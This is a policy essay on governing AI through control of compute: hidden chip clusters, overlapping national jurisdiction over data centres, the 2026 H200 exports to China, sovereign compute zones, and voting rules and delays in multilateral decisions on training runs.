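All this applies only to conduct that the law covers. The AI Act's threshold counts only the compute used in training, but developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training takes only 10²⁴ because the model tries each problem many times. To control such abilities, authorities would have to monitor much smaller training runs, and therefore much smaller sites.

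### Chips that no node can see

None of the three arrangements can control a chip that no node knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the third to fail first as violations require less compute.

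Larger data centres are easier to recognise from outside because of their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, where such equipment would look odd. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

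The number of places to search also grows. The first four columns below follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last two assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption:

| Size in H100 chips | Power | Outward sign | Data centres above this power | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 116 days | 28 hours |
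| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 3.2 years | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 32 years | 116 days |

Inspectors can mostly ignore a hidden site with 1,000 chips if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. But under the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the same site could break the rule in under two weeks. Better algorithms have a similar effect to lowering the limit. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, the sites that matter move down a row in the table roughly every two years.

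Satellites work well only for the largest sites in the table. In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better, but the results apply only when nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government were, they think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice, though one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

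Ownership records for AI chips are incomplete. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million have Chinese owners, and 3.36 million belong to either smaller known companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and use about a million as a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. Ownership data also don't show which building the chips are in, and the large sites that Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of all the chips.

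Most of the million chips without a known owner are probably doing ordinary work for firms that nobody has bothered to list. But a tenth of them in one secret place would equal the 100,000-chip data centre used as an example throughout. Tracking new chips from the factory would keep the number without a known owner from growing, which is a stronger reason for a compulsory register than smuggling alone.

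Smaller sites also change who has to cooperate. A government can photograph a large data centre from orbit without asking anyone. To find a small one, it may need electricity records from the local power company, permission to fly over the area, or a tip from somebody who works there. Electricity records are of limited use, since a load of 100 kilowatts is normal for millions of commercial customers. Spreading training over many sites makes this kind of monitoring harder still. The smaller the sites, the more an international agreement depends on national authorities and local companies, including some whose government doesn't want the sites found.

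## Data centres under several governments, and zones meant to answer to one

A government can shield a secret site from inspectors, but most large data centres depend on more than one government. The building stands in one country, the company that runs it often comes from another, and the chips nearly always depend on several more. Each of these connections gives a state a reason to claim authority over the data centre.

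### Four grounds for giving orders

A state's strongest claim to control a data centre is based on territory. The state can make rules for anything within its borders and enforce them through the police, the courts and the electricity supply.

A state can also give orders to its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls foreign operators "jurisdictional hooks", meaning that they give their home government legal power over a data centre otherwise outside its authority. For example, if an American company runs a data centre in Kenya, the US government can order it to refuse a customer there. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

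The United States also claims authority, through its export rules, over advanced chips after their first sale, on the grounds that American technology went into making them. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes how these rules apply to Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running AI models. Anyone who wants to send an H200 to China from a third country, or transfer one between two companies inside China, needs an American licence and should normally expect a refusal.

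Finally, a state can claim power over a service because its users live there. Italy did this in 2023 when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. This is a weak basis for stopping a training run, since a developer can train a model without serving any users.

An American-run data centre in Kenya, with Nvidia chips and German customers, could receive orders on all four grounds:

| Ground | Who can use it | Likely order | How a developer could avoid it |
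|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Kenya | Cut the power or seize the building | Use a site in another country |
| Operator's nationality | United States | Stop serving this customer | Hire an operator from elsewhere |
| Origin of the chips | United States | No replacements or extra chips | Buy chips from another supply chain |
| Users and their data | Germany and the EU | Pay a fine or leave the market | Stop serving Germans |

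A government with a legal claim over a data centre may be unable to control it. Richardson and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the governments. Kenyan police could reach the data centre within an hour, while an American court would have to work through the operator's head office.

### A study of 775 projects

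Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often an operator's nationality gives a foreign government a claim over a data centre. They used an AI-assisted search engine to look for data centre projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, then reviewed the entries by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 of those countries. The list runs to the third quarter of 2024 and includes supercomputers and cloud services, some of them only planned. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

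The study also weights each project by its reported investment, a rough proxy for computing power, because a simple count would treat a university's machine room like a billion-dollar campus. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the investment, which totals $360 billion. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American shares are 27% of projects and 56% of investment. Chinese companies operate 8% of all projects, which account for 5% of the investment.

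Operators from the host country account for only 11% of the investment. The study found no operator for another 36%, partly because planned projects often haven't named one. The American share would be 84% if American operators ran all of that 36%, and about 75% if it divided in the same way as the rest.

The share could also be too high, because Chinese projects often go unreported and few of them would have an American operator. A dollar of investment buys less computing power in countries where land, labour and equipment cost more. The researchers searched for "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up more government-backed schemes than ordinary commercial ones. The data predate the large Gulf projects announced in 2025.

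The study also estimates that the United States could claim some jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing capacity. It puts 54% of capacity on American soil and adds 48% of the remaining 46%. But the 54% comes from Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale data centres, the huge sites that serve the biggest cloud and internet companies, so it isn't a share of all computing. The result is best read as a sign that the United States could claim some jurisdiction over most large data centres, which doesn't mean it could switch them off.

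### How overlays add vetoes

In a jurisdictional overlay, where several governments have power over the same compute, each government that can stop a run adds a veto. If Kenya would accept runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP at the data centre but the United States would accept only up to 10²⁶, the site's cap is 10²⁶. The effect is the same as requiring unanimous approval, except that the governments never negotiated this rule and have no forum for changing it. If four governments each had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a run, about a third of runs would meet at least one objection.

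When governments disagree over whether a data centre should keep running, the one that wants it shut down usually gets its way. If the US government told the operator to shut down, Kenya could seize the building and hire other engineers, but it would have trouble getting software support and spare parts. If Kenya cut the power, the US government couldn't order it back on.

Orders to hand over information are harder to reconcile, because one government may demand records that another forbids the company to release. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States will have to negotiate its claims over foreign data centres with the host governments. It has already held such negotiations over the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

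Overlapping government authority at one site doesn't give anyone a veto over capability scaling in general, since a developer can move to a site with fewer governments involved. The chip supply is much harder to avoid. Every AI project in the study whose chips could be identified used American designs.

### One chip and the countries behind it

The H200's supply chain starts in the Netherlands, where ASML assembles the machines that print the finest patterns on the chip's silicon. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it send one to China. The machines contain German mirrors and an American light source, so the German and US governments could also delay a delivery. Once a machine is running in Taiwan, it can print chips for years, though the Dutch government can still withhold repairs and spare parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML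 could also disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 processors in Taiwan and mounts them beside their memory. No other company could take over this work at close to the same scale, so a stoppage there would cut off new H200s worldwide within months.

South Korea's position is weaker because it isn't the only possible supplier. SK Hynix makes memory for the H200, which needs six stacks of it, but the American company Micron also makes suitable memory. A Korean refusal would reduce the number of H200s without ending production, so South Korea lacks a full veto.

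Washington claims authority over the H200 chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because Nvidia designs them in California with American software. The American government therefore has a say over both the design and the finished product, but it still needs its allies' help to control the machines used to make the chips. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

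The Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States must all cooperate for this supply chain to produce a chip, and none of them can force the others to supply anything. If any of them refuses, by default no chip is made.

### The H200 sales to China

Buyers' governments can also veto supply, as China showed in 2026. The United States barred exports of the H200 chip to China until December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it.

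The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions in January. Officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, that American customers would not wait longer for their orders, and that no military user would have access to the chips, including remote access. An independent American laboratory also had to test a sample of the chips in the United States.

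TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and direct shipments from there to China still faced a presumption of refusal. The chips therefore had to travel through the United States, where a 25% tariff applied on arrival.

The imports also needed China's approval. According to Covington, Chinese officials reportedly told companies in January that they would approve imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. Fudan University's commentary says that routing the chips through the United States raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Accepting the payments and tests could also have looked like recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

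In May, the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The Next Web reported in *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* that no chips had shipped by the middle of that month. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that very few had shipped, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

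The first Nvidia H200 chips reached China in August, when it began granting import licences case by case. But James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that companies had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland. Many of the chips ended up in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

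By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

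| Government | What it had to allow | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chips leaving TSMC's factories | No known objection |
| United States | Tests and tariff on arrival, then export | About ten buyers approved, for up to 750,000 chips at 75,000 each |
| China | Import into the mainland | About 10,000 chips each for several companies, with about 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong |

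The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be only $4,000 per chip if it covered all 600,000. At a more plausible $30,000 each, it would have bought 80,000. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in another quarter, or the reported stockpile may be wrong. Either way, the number that officially reached the mainland seems to be in the tens of thousands, far below what Washington had approved.

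If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a company with 10,000 chips would need about 19 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's (5×10²⁶ FLOP). With all 600,000 chips in working data centres, the same run would take about ten days.

Trump said that China hadn't approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. According to Fudan University's commentary, this mistakes effect for cause, because the American conditions made the purchases unattractive. Both explanations are probably partly right. Chinese officials reportedly offered to let companies use limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

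Neither government could complete the sale alone, so this was in effect a quorum of two out of two. But it covered only one kind of chip, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. Some buyers were evidently willing to pay a lot to get round both vetoes, since the price of a server with eight H200s on the unofficial market roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

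### Certifying whole countries

A 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would replace this case-by-case bargaining with an International AI Organization that certifies states rather than companies or AI projects. To be certified, a state would have to show that it supervises its civilian AI developers to an agreed international standard.

Other states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from a country without a certificate, and could also stop selling that country AI chips and other inputs. A state might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified, which would discourage certified states from trading with uncertified ones.

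Trager and colleagues borrow from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Both put pressure on governments, which then put pressure on companies, rather than policing individual companies themselves.

Certification would suit a world with thousands of data centres, because the organisation would only have to assess each national regulator, not every training run. But a good regulator can still miss a dangerous project, and the model would already exist by the time the country lost its certificate. The restriction on imports would also be hard to apply, because a car designed with the help of AI looks like any other car, whereas chips are easier to recognise at a border.

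Power would rest mainly with whoever votes on the certificates. If ten of 15 council members had to approve a certificate, any six could keep a country out. The same six could also protect a member that had stopped supervising its developers, if withdrawing a certificate took ten votes too. States that received certificates at the start would therefore have a lasting advantage over later applicants, unless certificates expired and each renewal needed a new vote.

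The Financial Action Task Force decides by consensus, but this evidently doesn't give an accused country a veto, since Turkey and South Africa were both members when it put them on its list for closer monitoring. An AI organisation would find it harder to discipline the United States or China. Expelling the United States would mean asking other countries to give up American chips and software, and American officials would enforce most of the restrictions on selling chips to everyone else.

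### What would make a zone sovereign

Many governments would rather have their own compute than depend on such a vote. A sovereign compute zone is a site subject only to a chosen government's law. Whether a site really is one depends on who can switch it off, inspect it, resupply it and change the law that applies to it. If the chosen government holds only some of these powers, it shares control of the site with others.

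*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the Stargate campus, a planned ten-square-mile site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that the Emirati AI company G42 is paying for and building. G42 would own the buildings, while American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle would run the main AI systems in them.

The UAE could switch the campus off by cutting its electricity, and the American companies could do so by withdrawing their services. When Chavez wrote, the expected licence conditions included record-keeping, audits, American inspection rights and a ban on Chinese technology and staff. The American and Emirati governments were also discussing exports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year to the UAE, about 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American companies working there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 chips. Emirati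 law applies at the campus, but a change in American export rules could affect the campus almost as much.

Gulf projects differ in who runs the data centres. In an older project, Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's buildings, and disputes between the two companies go to arbitration in London rather than to the courts of either home country. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain plans to run some data centres itself, using Nvidia chips. At those sites, Washington would have a claim over the chips but no American operator to give orders to.

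A data embassy is meant to follow the law of a country other than the one it is in. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the premises a protected status like an embassy's. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would offer other countries something similar through three kinds of hub. The first would serve a single foreign government and follow that government's law. A private operator would run the second under a foreign country's law. The third would let customers of a Saudi provider keep their data under the law of a chosen foreign state.

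If France set up a hub of the first kind in Saudi Arabia, it could decide which training runs to allow there and who could inspect the servers. But Saudi Arabia would still control the electricity, the cooling water and the cables. Even if it honoured an agreement not to cut these off, it would still be physically able to. France would also need American permission to bring in advanced chips. China would probably be refused, because American rules presume a refusal for companies with a Chinese parent, even outside China.

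Huawei's large AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, comes closest to being a sovereign zone. The land, operator, power supply and chip designer are all Chinese. No foreign government has a right to inspect it, and it has no American operator through which the US government could close it.

Even China's chip supply isn't fully independent, because its factories still use older ASML machines that need maintenance and parts. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

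| | Stargate campus, UAE | French hub in Saudi Arabia | Horinger, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off? | UAE, American operators and, through them, Washington | France, or Saudi Arabia by cutting the power | China |
| Who can inspect it? | UAE, and the United States under the expected licence terms | France, and others if France agrees | China |
| Who can resupply it? | American chip companies, with Washington's permission | The same | Huawei, with some foreign machinery further back |
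| Who can change its law? | UAE, with American export rules on top | France, as long as the agreement with Saudi Arabia lasts | China |

### Whether zones spread power or move the veto

Supporters of sovereign zones can fairly say that delivered chips give the host lasting power. A campus running at 10²⁰ operations a second can complete more than six training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year without receiving another chip. If Washington refused all further licences, the host could keep using the chips it had, provided it could run the site without American staff.

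Host countries also gain leverage over their suppliers. If American companies placed 400,000 chips a year in the UAE, the Emirati government could cut the power to some of America's most valuable computing equipment. Breaking off relations would then hurt both sides, so the US government would probably be more careful about imposing new conditions than if all the chips were in the United States.

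The evidence that zones mainly move the veto to suppliers is stronger, though. Before and after its deal with Microsoft, G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez notes that the agreement didn't require these steps. G42 apparently took them because it valued American goodwill more than its Chinese ties. A supplier that can influence its customer's other business relationships has considerable power inside the zone.

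A data centre without American owners or lenders can still depend on American chips. The French AI company Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, for a data centre near Paris that is planned to use 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026). The article, co-written by the head of a consultancy that sells advice on sovereign AI, also cites a think tank's count in which Nvidia supplies the chips for 52% of national sovereign AI projects.

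If American suppliers refused to resupply the campus, the refusal would also hurt the host more each year. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's size, the same campus would need about four years to match the largest run two years from now. The host could still repeat today's largest runs but couldn't keep up with the frontier. American suppliers would thus have a veto over the host's further scaling, but they couldn't take away what it already had.

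Zones also spread the power to allow training runs more than the power to stop them. If ten zones have different laws and all would accept a developer as a customer, the developer can choose the zone with the highest limit. The other nine governments can block the run only at their own sites. But if all ten zones buy chips from one supply chain, the few governments that control it can still restrict every zone at once.

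The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands can currently each block a country's access to the best chips. If China had an independent supply chain that could make comparable chips in large numbers, a buyer would be cut off only if China refused as well. The existing suppliers would all lose influence, including those that had never used their veto.

China doesn't need to match Nvidia for this to happen, because a developer refused by other suppliers could still train with a smaller supply of chips, but more slowly. If a run takes 30 days at Colossus 2, a site with 7% of its capacity would need about 14 months, assuming that both use their chips equally well. A site with half the capacity would need 60 days, so the other suppliers' refusal would have delayed the developer by one month. The veto would fail much sooner for small runs.

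China is still far behind in making the most advanced chips, as Horinger's size shows. But Chinese AI chips already made up more than 41% of shipments in their home market in 2025, according to Fudan University's commentary, and one of DeepSeek's leading models runs on Huawei's chips. China could also supply other countries. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators in Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, and governments there could use a Chinese offer to bargain for easier terms from Washington.

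American officials have to decide how often to use their veto. Refusing to sell chips slows a rival now but gives it a reason to build its own factories. Nvidia has long argued for selling older chips to keep the revenue and the customers. The H200 sales tested that approach, and the result discouraged both camps in Washington because Beijing turned most of the chips away.

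## What distribution protects and what it costs

Under shared control, the H200 sales to China ended in deadlock, but each government had protected itself against terms it disliked. The choice between one authority and several therefore depends on which arrangement's failures do more harm.

### The case for requiring consent

The argument for distribution assumes that control over AI chips is a dangerous power, that a single holder may abuse it, and that nobody can abuse it if important decisions need several parties' consent.

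One objection to the first premise is that the power to stop training gives its holder neither an army nor a model, and that it weakens over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take between 1.1×10²⁵ and 2.8×10²² FLOP in two years. A cluster of 16 H100 chips could perform the lower amount of computation in about three weeks, and control over large data centres would then be worth much less.

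But a few years may be enough for an authority that stopped everyone else's training and exempted its own to build a lead that outlasted its control over chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes how a similar gap could open if a company's internal models pulled far ahead of those it sells, which might give the company great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative, but a government that controlled the chips could create such a gap on purpose. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments could abuse global control over compute in many ways.

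The second premise, that a single holder may abuse its power, seems hard to deny, but dividing power can make abuse more likely if each holder can act alone. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, explains why in its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. If any resident can order street repairs at the town's expense, residents order too many, because others pay most of the bill. Putting one commissioner in charge would cost the average taxpayer less. Likewise, if any of nine leaders could use a kill switch alone, nine people could abuse it instead of one.

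Supporters of distribution can reply that they want joint decisions. Suppose each of five governments has a 10% chance of backing an abusive shutdown and a 90% chance of backing a justified one. If three must agree and they judge independently, the chance of an abusive shutdown falls to 0.9% and the chance of a justified one rises to 99.1%. Requiring unanimity would almost rule out abuse but would let only 59% of justified shutdowns through. Joint decisions help less if some of the governments are allies who always vote together.

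A single authority could also answer to courts and voters, as critics of the June order against Anthropic wanted. That works reasonably well inside a democracy, but it does little for foreigners, who can't vote there, and no court can reliably enforce a judgment against both the United States and China.

The third premise is the weakest. Requiring consent protects only the parties whose consent is required, so three governments with signing keys could still agree to keep advanced AI from everyone else. The requirement can also be abused, because it allows a government to block a harmless training run to win a trade concession.

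Governments may also have to vote without seeing the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. A rival government voting on Anthropic's next model would presumably see even less.

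Aarne and Petrie propose limiting what the votes can do. They would put enforcement mechanisms only on specialised AI chips and never on personal devices, restrict the agreement to threats to international security, and have states write protections into their laws or constitutions. They add that an agreement based only on verification gives governments little new power to abuse, because chip owners always know what they are proving and can refuse illegal demands. These limits would help, but countries outside the agreement would still depend on the members to respect them, so consent gives those countries little of the protection it gives members against each other.

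### The price of another signature

Opponents of distribution argue that requiring more parties to consent makes deadlock more likely, that developers and governments will seek out the most lenient institution, and that the rules will arrive too late.

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, is the classic account of deadlock. A change passes only if every veto holder prefers it to the existing situation, so adding a veto holder never makes change easier and often makes it harder, particularly if the newcomer's views are far from everyone else's. But a newcomer whose views lie between those of the existing veto holders makes no difference, because it will accept anything they all accept.

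In the earlier example of five governments, when the cap lies between the limits of the strictest and the most permissive, the first can block any increase and the second any decrease. Giving vetoes to the other three doesn't make the cap any harder to change. If the United States and China had the most extreme views, their two vetoes would cause nearly all the deadlock, and giving Japan or Britain a veto would add little. In practice, negotiators would also argue about inspections, trade and military exemptions, and few additional governments would hold middle positions on all of these issues.

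Tsebelis's theory shows which changes are possible. Buchanan and Tullock also consider the time and effort it takes to agree on a change, and weigh these against the harm a member can expect from decisions made against its wishes. That harm falls as more members have to agree, and disappears under unanimity.

Agreement gets harder as a decision requires more votes, slowly at first and then steeply. If a decision needs three votes out of five and one government demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. If it needs all five, no government can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the benefit. If ease of agreement were all that mattered, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship, as *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, acknowledges. But *The Rule of Unanimity* points out that failing to act together is also a loss when joint action would have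 helped.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total. The costs in this table are invented, but they have the shape that Buchanan and Tullock describe:

| Votes needed out of 5 | Harm from adverse decisions | Cost of agreement | Total | Total if the harm triples | Total if agreement costs triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 155 | **65** |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | **40** | 90 | 70 |
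| 4 | 10 | 35 | 45 | **65** | 115 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

In the starting case, it is best to require three votes. If a bad decision would do three times as much harm, the best number rises to four. If reaching agreement does three times as much harm, perhaps because AI is advancing quickly while governments bargain, two votes are enough. If both harms triple, the best number is three again. Neither the claim that AI is too dangerous for one government to control nor the claim that it is too fast for a committee is therefore enough to settle the number, because the danger is a reason to require more votes and the speed is a reason to require fewer.

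Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different voting rules for different decisions, requiring near unanimity to take away established property rights and fewer votes for ordinary business. Permanently disabling a country's chips resembles confiscation, while pausing one training run for two weeks does much less damage. An agreement could reasonably require four votes out of five to disable chips and two to pause a run.

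They also expect people to accept smaller majorities when the same rules apply to everyone, because the winners then can't easily single out the losers. This is an argument for published thresholds over case-by-case approvals, and for Buterin's proposal, in which the weekly signatures work for every device or for none.

The theory assumes that members choose the rules without knowing which side of later votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one has a clear advantage, because a dominant group has no economic reason to grant the others an equal say. Both countries know that the United States has most of the chips and that China is short of them, so the calculation is more useful for working out what a neutral adviser would recommend than for predicting what either country would sign.

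### One institution or several

People disagree about forum shopping partly because they confuse two kinds of distribution, one where several governments share one decision and another where several institutions each do part of the work.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other international regimes to compare one central institution with several. They found that a central body has more political power and avoids duplicated work, but it can be slow and brittle, and strict rules may keep countries from joining. They thought a well-designed central body could deter forum shopping, but a badly designed one that nobody could replace might be worse than fragmentation.

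They also argued that forum shopping can be useful. The campaign to ban landmines in the 1990s is an example. The UN talks on landmines worked by consensus, so a few reluctant states could block a ban. Governments that wanted one negotiated a treaty elsewhere and signed it in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the world's AI compute.

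*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) argues for several overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Climate policy already works like this, with separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and groups of cities. Klein and Patrick favor the same approach for AI because governments need to make progress on several problems at once, different problems call for different members, and institutions can start with voluntary promises instead of waiting years for a treaty.

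The last reason is a fair reply to the objection that distribution is slow, since a small group can often act before a universal body has agreed on its agenda. But Klein and Patrick accept that overlapping institutions can leave gaps, duplicate work and make governments harder to hold to account. A dissatisfied country can also turn to a friendlier institution or set up a rival. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disputes between the major powers have left its governance extremely fragmented.

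The institutions would conflict much less if they had different jobs. Klein and Patrick list four such jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. A scientific panel could publish estimates of what new models can do, and a development fund could buy computing time for poorer countries, without either being able to license a training run. Forum shopping becomes dangerous when two institutions can each approve the same run, because the more lenient one then sets the limit. Permission for large runs should therefore go through one procedure, even if many governments vote in it.

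Someone would still have to carry out that procedure's decisions. IFP argues that managing the pace of AI will be impossible without a state authority that other governments, industry and the public trust. This is a problem for any plan that relies only on loose networks, but it doesn't mean the authority must make every decision alone.

Barnett argues that an agreement becomes harder to reach as more countries develop advanced AI, because it has to satisfy more of them. To keep restraint possible, Barnett recommends keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, where governments can track each new chip. That would make a shared decision easier to enforce, but the countries that supply chips would keep their vetoes regardless of the voting rules.

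### How far AI moves during a delay

The harm from slow decisions depends on how fast AI is improving. One measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half the time. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

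A delay of m months therefore multiplies the time horizon by 2 to the power of m/3.6. The table applies this to several procedures described earlier, starting from 27 hours:

| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizon | Resulting time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | Test ban council's vote on an inspection | 1.03-fold | 28 hours |
| 30 days | Snapback of sanctions on Iran | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
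| 3 months | One cycle of chip rules | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 12 months | A year's negotiation | 10-fold | 272 hours, or about 7 working weeks |
| 15 months | Iran's referral to the Security Council | 18-fold | 485 hours, or about 12 working weeks |

UN Secretary-General Guterres proposed a year for a global framework. If governments take the full year and the trend in task length continues, the framework will have to deal with models that can do tasks ten times as long as those its drafters could test at the start.

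The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. That would put a year's growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

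A tenfold increase also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time task length is multiplied by a given factor, so a tenfold rise from 27 hours should be a substantial advance, if the pattern holds for such long tasks.

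Progress may also speed up during the negotiations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, time horizons would grow 3.2-fold in a three-month rule cycle instead of 1.8-fold. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, so a year of negotiation might end after such AI exists.

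Slow decisions hold AI back where developers need permission for large training runs, but no worldwide rule requires that permission today. Distributing control is therefore most dangerous before the first agreement, when each additional party can prolong the period without limits.

Barnett adds that some of the losses are permanent. Governments can later accept inspections they once refused, but they can hardly make researchers forget a better algorithm. A developer cannot prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, because normal training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett also warns that there may be no clear signal before it is too late to act. By contrast, a training run that governments delay by mistake can start a month later.

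That asymmetry favours a restrictive default for the largest runs, although pauses have downsides too. IFP points out that more advanced AI could bring new cures and faster economic growth, and that a hasty reaction to a crisis might lead to a crude measure such as a ban on data centres. It would rather agree in advance on which activities are too risky, then move chips and researchers from those into applications and safety research. Unlike a ban, this would keep existing models available. A government might also use an emergency pause to entrench itself in power, which could be as hard to undo as a dangerous model.

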